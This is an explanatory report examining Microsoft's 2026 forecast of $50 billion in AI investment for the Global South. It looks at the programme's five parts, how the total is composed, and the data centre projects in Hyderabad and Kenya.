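# Microsoft's $50 Billion AI Programme for the Global South and Its Five Parts

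## What Microsoft announced in New Delhi

In February 2026, Microsoft said it was "on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade" to bring artificial intelligence to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It made the announcement at the India AI Impact Summit, a five-day international meeting in New Delhi. The company tied the money to a five-part programme: infrastructure, technology and skills for schools and nonprofits, languages, local applications, and the measurement of AI use.

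Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, set out the programme and the case for it in a company blog post dated 17 February, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*. Deccan Herald (2026) dates the announcement to Wednesday the 18th, as it already was in India, and reports Smith's explanation that the total includes $17.5 billion already promised to India. Smith made the case again in a keynote on 19 February. Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026), gives the deadline for the $50 billion as "by the end of this year", but that must be a slip by Smith or the transcriber, because the post gives the end of the decade and Smith told the Indian broadcaster NDTV the same that week.

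### The summit

New Delhi hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. The Indian government built the summit's programme around development. Its backgrounder, the Press Information Bureau's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), lists three "sutras", or guiding principles (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working themes, including retraining workers and fairer access to the resources needed to build AI. The official aim, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), was to democratise AI and "bridge the AI divide". Smith and Crampton tailored their post to that agenda and cited the sutras.

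At the summit, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration with broad aims and little operational detail (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Leading AI companies also signed voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve how they test those systems in neglected languages. Both commitments overlap with parts of Microsoft's programme.

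Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and its rival Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power. Microsoft's $50 billion was large but not the largest pledge of the week, and it has to be spread across many countries, while the Indian firms' money goes to one. Some policymakers told Nolan that the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

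### Two terms

"AI diffusion" means the spread of AI use through a population, as distinct from the building of AI systems. Microsoft began using the phrase with its first AI Diffusion Report in November 2025, which it introduced in *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025). Its later reports measure diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (a tool such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) during a given period.

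The United States leads the world in AI infrastructure and in developing the most advanced models, but Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranks it only 24th in AI use.

"Global South" is harder to define. It is not strictly geographical, since India and Mexico lie north of the equator, and there is no agreed list of members. UN Trade and Development counts Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia (except Israel, Japan and South Korea) and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). That definition includes the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, two rich countries that are also the two economies with the highest AI use in the world. Smith and Crampton do not list the countries they mean, but they include the Middle East among the regions where Microsoft is investing, so spending in a wealthy Gulf state could be counted together with spending in Malawi.

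### The argument from electricity

Microsoft's argument begins with electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because it spread through every industry and raised productivity. In the keynote, Smith said that the first power station opened in lower Manhattan 144 years ago and that 700 million people still have no electricity. Smith argued that electricity brought prosperity and that the places that waited for it fell behind.

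Smith told the summit that the gap between rich and poor countries results "more than anything else" from this divide in technology. In the post, Smith and Crampton claim only that unequal access to electricity made a growing gap worse. The second claim is much easier to defend. Rich countries could afford grids sooner, so cause and effect run in both directions, and there are rival explanations for the gap. Dependency theorists, for instance, trace it to economic relations set up under colonial rule.

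Microsoft argues that AI is now spreading just as unevenly, with use in the Global North at roughly twice the Southern rate, and that without urgent action the new divide will prolong the old one. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a UN panel also warned in the middle of the year that AI's rapid spread could deepen inequality between countries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* (2026).

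Smith and Crampton write that if a "young and growing population" takes up AI broadly and uses it well, poorer countries have a real prospect of catch-up growth, perhaps the biggest such opportunity of the century. On the podcast Tools and Weapons, Smith said that historically, the countries that grow most over the decades are not necessarily the ones that produced the technology. By this reasoning, a country could benefit from AI without having its own OpenAI.

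This is the least supported step. Smith and Crampton do not estimate how much growth AI use would bring, and their argument depends heavily on the condition that AI is "used well". AI use has also followed wealth so far. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, a technical paper from Microsoft's own AI for Good Lab, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between income per person and AI use across economies, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly. Poorer countries could still catch up, but they would have to break with this pattern.

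The last step concerns who pays. No single company can cover the cost of data centres, networks and power, so Smith called for private capital, from technology firms and others, alongside government funding. He also wanted governments to create demand for AI, which he described as the only way to get "the wheels of the market spinning". The post says that nonprofits also have work to do, and that it is hard to imagine meeting the need without foreign direct investment, including from international technology firms. Microsoft is one of those firms, and some of the demand that governments create would be for its products.

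Competition is also a factor. In *Microsoft*, an article for the German technology site heise, Knobloch notes that Smith had warned in the Financial Times earlier in the year of China's dominance in emerging markets and called on international development banks to invest.

### Where the comparison is weak

Before a household can get electricity, somebody has to build a power station and a substation and run a wire to the home, though solar panels have recently loosened this requirement. AI doesn't need its own connection to each household. When a person types a question into a phone, the existing network carries it to a server, which may be on another continent, and the answer comes back in seconds. A country can therefore have many AI users and hardly any data centres. It can import electricity too, but it still needs a grid to carry that power to each household.

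This helps explain the difference in pace. Microsoft counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI within three years. AI could spread that quickly because it used phones and networks that were already in place. Price also affects adoption. In its January 2026 report, Microsoft attributes the surging popularity in Africa of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, to its free chatbot, its openly licensed model and promotion with partners such as Huawei.

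Lack of electricity also explains little of today's gap in AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 88.9 percent of people in the Global South have access to electricity, 65.7 percent use the internet, 48.2 percent have basic digital skills, and 15.4 percent use AI. Most of those who do not use AI therefore have access to electricity, although their supply may not be reliable.

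Misra and colleagues calculated AI use as a share of people online in the 15 economies with the lowest internet use, out of 111 for which they had separate estimates. The average was 23 percent, compared with 20 percent in the other economies. In Zambia, 12 percent of the working-age population uses AI, but the share is 34 percent among those with internet access. They conclude that lack of access, not lack of interest, holds people back in these countries.

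That is encouraging for anyone who builds networks, but there are reasons to discount it somewhat. The first people online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than the rest, and Misra and colleagues warn that people who come online later may differ in skills and connection quality. Their formula also sets a minimum for the number of devices in poorly equipped countries, and dividing by a small online population magnifies any error this introduces.

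The regional totals suggest that wider internet access would close much of the gap in AI use, but not all of it. Dividing Microsoft's percentages for AI use by those for internet use gives about 23 AI users for every 100 people online in the Global South and about 31 in the North. If the South had the North's level of internet access and kept its own ratio, AI use there would rise from 15 to about 21 percent, closing a little under half of the gap. This calculation is rough because one figure covers people of working age and the other covers the whole population. Closing the rest of the gap would depend on other factors, and the obvious candidates are skills, language, cost and usefulness.

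The weakness of the comparison therefore matters more for some parts of the programme than others. The case for internet access still holds, because a connection is the closest thing AI has to a household wire. The idea that people need data centres nearby before they can use AI is harder to support. There are other reasons to want data centres close to home. At the summit, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said that a government or hospital that depends on a foreign provider does not hold "the turn-on and turn-off button". But a local data centre may not give them that control if a foreign company owns it.

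### The five parts and the places named

The programme itself is less sweeping than the argument for it. Its five parts are these:

1. **Infrastructure:** Microsoft builds data centres to serve the Global South and works with network companies to extend internet access.
2. **Technology and skills:** It gives or discounts digital tools to schools and nonprofits, and it trains people to use AI.
3. **Languages:** It supports the collection of language data, the development of models and the testing of AI in languages that current systems handle less well than English.
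4. **Local applications:** Its researchers work with local partners on local problems, chiefly farming and food supply.
5. **Measurement:** It estimates how far AI use has spread and shares data with international bodies.

In the keynote, Smith grouped the first four parts into three tasks. Smith also challenged the summits on measurement, describing them as disconnected islands. Smith said governments and companies should set clear goals, adopt common measures, and ask each year whether they had made twelve months of progress.

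The table lists the places and partners that Smith and Crampton name under each part.

| Part | Countries and regions | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | India, Mexico; Africa, South America, Southeast Asia, Middle East | Cassava Technologies and Mawingu (network builders in Africa); Trusted Tech Alliance (16 technology companies) |
| Technology and skills | India | India's national education and workforce training authorities |
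| Languages | India, Japan, Korea, Singapore; Africa | Masakhane African Languages Hub; Gates Foundation; UK government; MLCommons (AI testing); Karya; The Collective Intelligence Project; Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity |
| Local applications | Kenya, India; Sub-Saharan Africa, East Africa, South Asia | Government of Kenya; NASA Harvest; East Africa Grain Council; UNDP AI Hub for Sustainable Development; FAO (the UN food agency); The Nature Conservancy |
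| Measurement | India | World Bank; OECD; WIPO (the UN intellectual property agency) |

India appears in every row, usually with a specific project, such as a training scheme for teachers or the monitoring of rice farming in Punjab. This is partly courtesy to the host and partly a reflection of the size of Microsoft's business there. Kenya has a food-security project and speech recognition in six of its languages. Other countries get much less detail. Mexico is mentioned once, in a list of places with new infrastructure. Singapore appears only because institutions there help to write AI tests. So do institutions in Japan and Korea, which UN Trade and Development places in the Global North.

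The post names no country in South America or the Middle East. It does not mention Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria or Pakistan, each of which has more than 200 million people. A Kenyan official can ask the East Africa Grain Council about the results of the food-security project, but the post gives an official in Peru only the name of the continent, with no local project or partner to ask about.

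## What the $50 billion includes

Smith and Crampton give few details about the money or the places. Their post includes the $50 billion total, two figures for an earlier year's spending and one language fund of $5.5 million, but they don't split the total by country or by part.

The $50 billion as a whole is a forecast of Microsoft's spending. Press coverage made this unclear, and a reader of the headlines could take the whole sum for a binding commitment, new money on top of existing plans, or a gift.

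### A forecast

Microsoft said it is "on pace to invest" $50 billion, which is a projection rather than a promise. The headlines of Digital Watch's *Microsoft pledges $50bn for AI in Global South* and Outlook Business' *Microsoft to Invest $50 Bn to Bridge Global AI Divide* use firmer verbs, although both articles keep "on pace" in the text. Deccan Herald wrote that Microsoft "will invest" the money, while Sultan, reporting for Reuters, kept the company's wording.

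The wording looks deliberate, because Smith and Crampton use stronger terms elsewhere in the post. They write that Microsoft "committed to" helping 20 million people earn AI credentials by 2028, and they call its target for internet access a goal. A binding commitment to spend $50 billion would also require someone Microsoft owed the money to, such as a government with a contract, and a consequence for not spending it. Smith and Crampton mention neither. If demand in Brazil is lower than expected, Microsoft can build less there without breaking a promise.

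Microsoft also does not describe the money as additional to earlier plans. Some of it isn't, since the Indian investment that Smith linked to the total was already two months old when he spoke. Most of the money goes into data centres from which Microsoft will sell services. A much smaller sum goes to schools, nonprofits and training, and an unknown part of that is gifts.

### Five years at the old rate

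According to Smith and Crampton, Microsoft invested more than $8 billion in data centre infrastructure "serving the Global South" and more than $2 billion in technology and skills programmes there in its fiscal year from July 2024 to June 2025. The total is a little over $10 billion, or about $50 billion over five years at that rate.

This is probably how Microsoft arrived at its number, though Smith and Crampton do not explain the calculation. They also do not say when the count begins or in which year the decade ends. Microsoft (2025) put the end of the decade in 2029 in an account of its spending in the United Arab Emirates, but many people would say 2030. The table shows how much the choice matters.

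| Period counted | Length | Needed per year | Compared with $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to December 2029 | 5.5 years | $9.1 billion | 9 percent less |
| July 2025 to June 2030 | 5 years | $10 billion | the same |
| January 2026 to December 2030 | 5 years | $10 billion | the same |
| January 2026 to December 2029 | 4 years | $12.5 billion | 25 percent more |

Microsoft would have to spend faster than it already did only over the shortest period. Over any of the others, it could keep its spending flat and still reach the total. Smith and Crampton write that the company has "steadily increased" its investment in infrastructure across these regions, and even modest growth would take it well past $50 billion. If annual spending rose by 10 percent a year from $10 billion, the next five years would total about $67 billion. The forecast is therefore easy to meet, unless Microsoft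 means the shortest period or expects its growth in these countries to stop.

The $8 billion was for data centres "serving" the Global South. A data centre can serve customers in another country, so the money need not all have gone into buildings in the Global South. Smith and Crampton say that it includes new infrastructure in India, Mexico and several regions, but they do not say what else it includes.

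### Grants, donations and discounts

The $2 billion combines cash grants, donated technology, training programmes, and products sold to schools and nonprofits below the market price. Smith and Crampton do not say how much each contributes. Cash is easy to value and an accountant can trace the cost of training, but donated and discounted software is harder to value.

The value of donated software depends on how it is measured. Suppose Microsoft gives a college 1,000 one-year licences for an office program with a hypothetical list price of $60. The gift is worth $60,000 at list price, but it costs Microsoft almost nothing to supply the extra copies because the program already exists. If the college would have paid only $5 a licence, or used a free alternative such as LibreOffice, it gains at most $5,000.

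Discounts are harder still. If Microsoft sells the college those licences for $10 each, it can report a discount of $50,000 while collecting $10,000 that it might not otherwise have earned. Software companies often charge less in poor countries because few customers there would pay the full price, so a price that is "below-market" by Seattle standards can be normal in Lusaka. Cheap licences in schools can also bring in later customers, since students who learn on one company's products may want them at work.

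AI services are a partial exception. A free AI assistant costs its provider money each time somebody uses it, because every question uses computing power and electricity. The cost measure therefore carries more weight for AI than for an office program, but a list price can still be far higher than the cost.

LINGUA Africa, the only fund for which Smith and Crampton give an amount, offers $5.5 million for work on African languages, and Microsoft is only one of several organisations behind it. The whole fund equals about 0.3 percent of the yearly $2 billion, and Microsoft would spend that much in about five hours at $10 billion a year.

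### India's part

India is the largest known part of the $50 billion. Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for the country in December 2025, which is 35 percent of the total if the total includes it. According to Deccan Herald's paraphrase of Smith, it does. In the direct quotation, Smith only links the two sums, giving the same need for infrastructure as the reason for both. The paraphrase is still the natural reading, because it would be very odd for a Global South total to leave out Microsoft's biggest investment in Asia.

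Later reports give a higher figure for India, $20.5 billion. Rediff's *Microsoft Boosts India's Digital Infrastructure With Fourth Cloud Region* (2026) explains that this adds the $17.5 billion to an earlier $3 billion from January 2025, so Microsoft had not raised its offer. Microsoft said in December 2025 that the larger sum came on top of the smaller one, which it expected to finish spending by the end of 2026. Part of the $3 billion therefore predates the New Delhi summit. If Microsoft still counts all of it toward the $50 billion, India's share rises to 41 percent.

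The $17.5 billion covers calendar years 2026 to 2029, or about $4.4 billion a year. Microsoft lists cloud and AI infrastructure, training, and "ongoing operations", including its workforce of more than 22,000 people in Bengaluru, Hyderabad and other Indian cities. Many of these employees develop products that Microsoft sells worldwide, such as Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI assistants. Their salaries benefit the Indian economy, but improving products for customers in richer countries would not ordinarily count as bringing AI to the Global South.

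Microsoft has not said whether the $50 billion includes Indian salaries. Smith and Crampton's $8 billion for the earlier year covers only data centre infrastructure. If Microsoft counts the salaries, it is using a broader definition for the total than for that yearly figure, and it will reach $50 billion sooner. If it leaves them out, India's share must be smaller than 35 percent.

### The Gulf

In September 2026 Smith announced a plan to invest more than $10 billion in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), which carries the Reuters interview, reports that Smith declined to break down the sum by country or project, citing security as one reason. Iran and its opponents had been at war since 28 February, and attacks had hit Amazon's data centres in the region. Microsoft also plans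 to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East.

Like the Indian sum, this one covers more than construction. 新浪网's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), a Chinese report of the announcement, describes it as combining capital spending, which buys lasting things such as buildings and servers, with operating spending, which covers running costs such as wages.

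Microsoft's account of its business in the UAE gives an idea of how such a total divides between capital and other spending. For 2026 to 2029, Microsoft planned to spend more than $7.9 billion there, of which about $5.5 billion was capital spending on AI and cloud infrastructure. The other $2.4 billion, or 30 percent, was for local operating expenses and the "cost of goods sold", meaning the direct cost of supplying its services. For 2023 to 2025, it also counted the $1.5 billion it paid for a stake in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, a purchase that is an investment but does not by itself build anything.

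If India's $17.5 billion were split in the same proportions, about $5.3 billion would go to running costs. The real share could well be higher, because Microsoft has more than 20 times as many staff in India as in the UAE.

The evidence suggests that at least some of the Gulf money counts towards the $50 billion, although the Geo News report does not connect the two sums and Microsoft doesn't seem to have settled the matter elsewhere. Smith and Crampton name the Middle East among the regions covered by the $8 billion, and the UAE is a large part of Microsoft's business there. Microsoft's capital spending in the UAE was more than $4.6 billion between 2023 and the end of 2025, an average of $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion a year, depending on when in 2023 the count starts. If spending in the fiscal year to June 2025 was close to that average, the UAE alone accounted for about a fifth of the $8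 billion. A forecast that extends that year's spending into the future would therefore include the UAE.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping the investments it had planned before the war and adding to them. The war began 11 days after the $50 billion post, so the older part of the Gulf plan already existed when Microsoft made its forecast. Microsoft had announced the UAE's $7.9 billion in November 2025, and that money could make up most of the new $10 billion.

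The next table assumes that the $50 billion includes both India's $17.5 billion and a full $10 billion for the Gulf. The population figures are approximate, and the last row excludes China, which has 1.4 billion people.

| Destination | Sum | Share of $50 billion | People | Sum per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $17.5 billion | 35 percent | 1.46 billion | $12 |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait | $10 billion | 20 percent | 55 million | $180 |
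| Rest of the Global South | $22.5 billion | 45 percent | 3.9 billion | $6 |

Four rich countries would receive about 30 times as much per person as the countries in the last row. After India's share, $32.5 billion would remain for the other countries, and counting the Gulf plan would reduce that by almost a third. Even the $6 per person is an average across countries as different as Mexico and Malawi, and a company that sells computing services has more customers in Mexico.

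These figures are only a rough guide. Microsoft gives the Gulf sum as a minimum, the plan may run a year longer than the $50 billion forecast, and a data centre in Abu Dhabi can serve users in East Africa. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab also has a centre in Abu Dhabi, whose researchers have helped to train models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania and Kenya. But these benefits depend on what people use the computers for, which a dollar total doesn't show.

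### Next to Microsoft's other spending

Fifty billion dollars is a huge sum for most of the countries concerned but fairly ordinary for Microsoft. The company's capital spending was more than $145 billion in the fiscal year to June 2026, including $41 billion in the last three months, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. At that quarterly rate, Microsoft spends $50 billion in under four months. The $10 billion a year for the Global South equals about 7 percent of the annual figure. Counting only the $8 billion for data centres, which is a fairer comparison, the share is 5.5 percent.

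But the $8 billion comes from the previous fiscal year, and Microsoft's spending has grown quickly since then. The company paid $64.6 billion for property and equipment in the year to June 2025 and $115.9 billion in the year after, not counting some leased data centres. The $8 billion was about 12 percent of the first sum and would be only 7 percent of the second. Data centre spending for the Global South would have had to rise to about $14.4 billion to keep its share. With another $2 billion a year for schools and training, Microsoft would then pass $50 billion in little more than three years.

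Microsoft could therefore meet the forecast by investing a flat $10 billion a year, even if the Global South's share of its investment fell by nearly half. Computing capacity would still grow in the poorer countries, but much more slowly than in the richer ones. The programme's stated purpose is to close a gap between North and South, so the share may be a better guide than the total.

Accounting choices can also change totals of this size without changing what is built. In July 2026 Microsoft cut its forecast of annual capital spending from $190 billion to $175 billion, according to *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026), published by the Chinese business news site Yicai. Microsoft counts long leases that work much like purchases as capital spending, but it expected to sign more ordinary rental contracts, which it does not count. This accounting difference lowered the forecast by $15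 billion, one and a half times a year of spending on the Global South.

The Gulf plan looks similar at this scale. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called it "a drop in the bucket" next to global AI spending, but also a vote of confidence in a region that the war had made look risky. A sum that is very small for Microsoft may still determine whether a particular country gets a data centre.

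### Ordinary business under a new name

Microsoft may have taken commercial investment it would have made anyway and renamed it a programme for the Global South. There is a good deal of evidence for this. Smith and Crampton's own yearly figures show that Microsoft was already spending at the forecast rate before it announced the programme. Microsoft also said that its challenge in the UAE was keeping up with demand, and it named its shareholders first among those who benefit from its investments there.

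The business case in India is just as clear. Puneet Chandok, who runs Microsoft in India and South Asia, said the country produces nearly 20 percent of the world's data but has about 3 percent of its data centre capacity, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India, bets big on AI infrastructure*. He called the gap India's biggest opportunity of the decade, and it is also an opportunity for a seller of data centre services. According to Rediff, companies already using Microsoft's new Hyderabad cloud region include the Adani Group, HDFC Bank and Bajaj Finserv, all large, paying customers.

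The reply is that poor countries need foreign investment whatever its motive. Smith and Crampton come close to this argument when they appeal for foreign capital. A clinic that keeps its records on a nearby server benefits whether or not Microsoft makes a profit. Profit may help, since a company has a reason to repair and expand something that earns money, while a donor can lose interest or have its budget cut.

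This is a sound answer to anyone who thinks a commercial motive spoils the investment, but the sceptic questions whether the programme changes anything. Development banks use the term "additionality" for the part of an investment that would not have happened without the scheme. If Microsoft was going to build in Hyderabad and Abu Dhabi regardless, the buildings are useful but the programme added nothing to them. Commercial motives also determine where the money goes. Companies invest first where customers can pay, so they tend to have the least reason to invest in the countries that most need outside capital.

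How much the host country benefits also depends on what the money buys. Constellation Research reports that about two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If the proportion is similar in India or Kenya, most of the capital sum goes to chip suppliers abroad rather than into the local economy, and the equipment it buys will need replacing within several years. The host country still gets the use of the machines, along with construction work, some permanent jobs and a customer for its power companies.

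The objection is weaker for the $2 billion a year for schools, nonprofits and training, because Microsoft would have little commercial reason to make some of the cash grants in that sum. But the sum also includes discounts, which may be partly ordinary pricing, and without a breakdown it is impossible to say how much of the money the objection does not apply to.

### No running total

Microsoft does not appear to have published a progress report on the $50 billion, or a breakdown by country or part, between February and early December 2026. The end of its fiscal year in June would have been a convenient time to do so. Comparing new figures with the $8 billion and the $2 billion would have shown whether spending was rising, and whether it was rising as fast as in the rest of the company.

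Nobody outside Microsoft can yet carry out the yearly check on the $50 billion that Smith called for at the summit. An outsider would need to know the start date, which countries are included, whether salaries and share purchases count, and how Microsoft values discounts. The UAE account includes most of this information for one country. It gives the years, separates capital from running costs, and lists share purchases separately. Microsoft could publish the same details for Kenya or Brazil.

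## Data centres, electricity and national control

Most of the $50 billion will go into data centres, which Microsoft groups into cloud regions. A cloud region is a set of data centres in one area from which a company sells computing and AI services. According to Baxtel, a site that lists data centres, a dedicated network links the buildings, which are close enough to keep the delay between them within a fixed limit. Microsoft has more than 80 regions in 34 countries and sells most of their capacity under the name Azure.

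Newer regions usually contain three "availability zones", each with its own power source, network and cooling. If one zone fails, the others take over, according to Telangana Today's *Microsoft unveils Azure Cloud availability zones in central India* (2021). A bank that runs its payment system in all three zones can keep processing payments during a fire in one.

### What a local region changes

In *New planned datacenter region in India* (2022), Microsoft announced a data centre region for Hyderabad, advertising faster access and "local data residency", meaning that a customer's data stays on machines inside the country.

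Nearby data centres reduce delay slightly. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so every 1,000 kilometres between a user and a server adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip. Someone in Nairobi whose request goes to a server 6,000 kilometres away waits at least 60 milliseconds longer than someone next door to it. That delay matters for a voice call, or for software that sends hundreds of requests one after another, but hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write its answer.

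Data residency matters more, because some regulators require it. India's rules are strictest for financial services, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft brings its fourth Indian cloud region online in Hyderabad* (2026). A bank or ministry under such rules may be unable to use a cloud service until the provider has a data centre in the country, however good the network is.

Building data centres in a country does not guarantee that people there will use them, because some of the computing power may go to customers abroad. Telangana Today's *Microsoft to expand Data Centres in Hyderabad* (2023) reported that Microsoft planned its Hyderabad data centres to serve Azure customers "in India and worldwide".

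An office near a data centre may still use AI that runs on another continent, because AI models need specialised chips, which cloud companies tend to install in a few regions first. Microsoft opened the Hyderabad region with "eligible" services and said that others would follow. The Next Web points out that a region can open before every service is available in it. Customers who need their data to stay in India therefore have to check each AI service separately.

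### Hyderabad

The Hyderabad region opened on 6 August, when Microsoft (2026) announced that it was generally available, meaning that any customer could use it. Rediff carried the news the same day. Prokerala gives a September date, in a news agency story it published on the 21st about a launch where Puneet Chandok, the head of Microsoft in India, spoke. That launch was probably a ceremony or press event for a region already in use.

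By then the project was more than four years old. Microsoft and the state government of Telangana announced it in March 2022, with sites at Chandanvelly, Ellikatta and Kottur, according to ThePrint. The original plan was for three data centres with at least 100 megawatts (MW) of computing load each, not counting the power for cooling. In January 2023 Microsoft doubled the number to six, which it would build over 10 to 15 years.

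Microsoft has not said how much of this it has finished. Digital Terminal's *Microsoft to Open Its Largest India Data Centre in Hyderabad by Mid-2026* noted before the launch that the exact capacity was undisclosed. Microsoft compared the region's area to two of Kolkata's Eden Gardens cricket stadiums, but this does not indicate its computing power. If the first three data centres follow the 2022 plan, they will eventually draw about 300 MW, or 15 percent of the 2,000 MW of data centre capacity that Chandok says India has now. The load on opening day was probably lower, since companies usually fill such buildings in stages.

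India has more than 500,000 MW of generating capacity, so 300 MW is a tiny addition nationally. The local grid is a bigger concern. The Lowy Institute's *India emerges data centre hub* warns that most of the recently announced projects are in states where urban demand for power is already straining supply. Chandok expects India's data centres to reach 12,000 to 14,000 MW by 2035, six or seven times today's capacity.

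Microsoft has signed long-term contracts in India linked to more than 1,000 MW of new solar, wind and hybrid projects, of which over 630 MW are running. It also says it matches all its electricity use worldwide with renewable energy. The matching is annual, so Microsoft buys as much renewable electricity over a year as it consumes, but not necessarily at the same hour or in the same place. Solar farms produce nothing at midnight, when the servers in Hyderabad still draw power from the grid. The Lowy Institute expects large data centres in India to depend mainly on state grids despite the companies' renewable pledges.

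The contracts would also supply less power than their rated capacity, because solar and wind farms in India produce, very roughly, a quarter of that capacity on average. A thousand megawatts would therefore supply about 250 MW on average, and Microsoft has three other regions in the country that also need power. The contracts still add clean power that the grid might not otherwise have had.

### Water

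Microsoft says the Hyderabad region uses no water for cooling. Older data centres often cool their machines by evaporating water in towers. In the newer design, coolant circulates past the chips in a closed loop, and air-cooled chillers outside the building remove the heat. Microsoft fills the loop once and uses no more water in normal operation, according to Axios' *Microsoft points to lower water use in AI era* (2026).

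This is a substantial improvement for a dry region, but cooling with air generally takes more electricity than cooling by evaporation, and power stations use water too. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, calculated that including the water used to generate power would roughly triple a data centre's total, according to The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026), which carries a New York Times investigation.

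The same investigation obtained Microsoft's internal forecasts. In 2025 the company expected its data centres in Pune, a city of seven million with severe water shortages, to need 1.9 billion litres of water a year by 2030. After the newspaper contacted Microsoft, the company gave a new forecast of 237 million litres, almost 90 percent lower, and declined to explain the change. Better cooling may account for much of the difference, but people in Pune cannot check either forecast because Microsoft does not publish figures for each location.

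Data centres create few lasting jobs. Microsoft (2025) expected more than 5,490 construction jobs in Hyderabad at the peak, but says a finished data centre building typically has about 50 employees, working in shifts. Most of the benefit to India therefore has to come from what customers do with the computers.

The early customers are companies such as HDFC Bank, which already uses Microsoft's Pune region and wants Hyderabad as a standby site in case Pune fails. The new region makes HDFC's existing service safer rather than bringing the cloud to a customer who had none. Demand from such companies shows why Microsoft could build in Hyderabad without the government promising to buy anything.

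### Olkaria

Microsoft had no such customer base in Kenya. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field in the Rift Valley about 100 kilometres from Nairobi. Geothermal plants run on heat from underground and, unlike solar farms, produce power day and night. G42 would lead construction of the site, which would house a new Azure region for East Africa. Brad Smith called it the "single biggest step forward" for digital technology in Kenya's history.

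The companies planned to open a 100 MW first phase in 2026 and eventually expand to 1,000 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center*. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenyan officials and Microsoft executives knew in August 2025 that the centre would not be online by its target of May 2026. A month later, the developers had not broken ground.

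Ruto blames a shortage of electricity. In a speech in Nairobi in late April 2026, he said the data centre would need a third of the country's capacity and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to switch it on. Kenya has 3,000 to 3,200 MW of installed capacity, and demand reached a record 2,444 MW in January. The table compares the two phases with that supply.

| | First phase, 100 MW | Full plan, 1,000 MW |
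|---|---|---|
| Share of installed capacity | about 3 percent | about a third |
| Compared with record demand | 4 percent | 41 percent |
| Compared with Olkaria's present output of about 950 MW | about a tenth | slightly more than all of it |

Ruto's "third" is right for the full plan, and "half the country" is only a moderate exaggeration, but neither applies to the first phase. On paper, Kenya's generating capacity exceeds peak demand by at least 550 MW, although dry or windless weather reduces what the plants can deliver. Supplying an extra 100 MW would have been difficult but possible.

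The $1 billion would not have paid for 1,000 MW anyway. Nxtra expects to spend $150 million on a 44 MW data centre it is building outside Nairobi. At that price per megawatt, $1 billion would buy less than 300 MW, and the cost of AI chips would reduce that further. Ruto compared the power needed for a distant expansion with the budget for the project's first stage. The story was also useful to him, because his government wants to raise $38 billion for energy and other projects, and he faces an election in 2027.

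A dispute over payment is the better explanation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reports that Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, a government investment agency, gave a similar account on the record. In allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), Okoth says that the main obstacle was who would carry the risk. G42 reportedly wanted state guarantees for the whole expansion, which would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment. Semafor adds that Kenya's Treasury never approved the funding.

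Such a guarantee works like a minimum order. For example, if Kenya had promised to buy $80 million of computing a year and its ministries had used only $30 million, it would still have owed the other $50 million for idle machines. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* reports that power companies often ask for such a promise before they build, but cloud companies do not typically ask host governments for one.

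Microsoft had a reason to ask, because one industry estimate put the load of all East Africa's data centres at 30 MW in 2025, and even the first phase at Olkaria would have been more than three times that. If private customers did not appear, someone would lose money. Kenya's government was also short of money and under pressure to spend on health and education. Smith told the New Delhi summit that governments should create demand for AI, but he did not mention the risk that a government that promises demand has to pay for it even if it doesn't materialise.

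Philip Thigo, Kenya's special technology envoy, denied that the project had been suspended, in Lusige's *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies* (2026). John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, said in Mwanaspoti's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* that the talks "have not collapsed". Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might choose a smaller version of the project.

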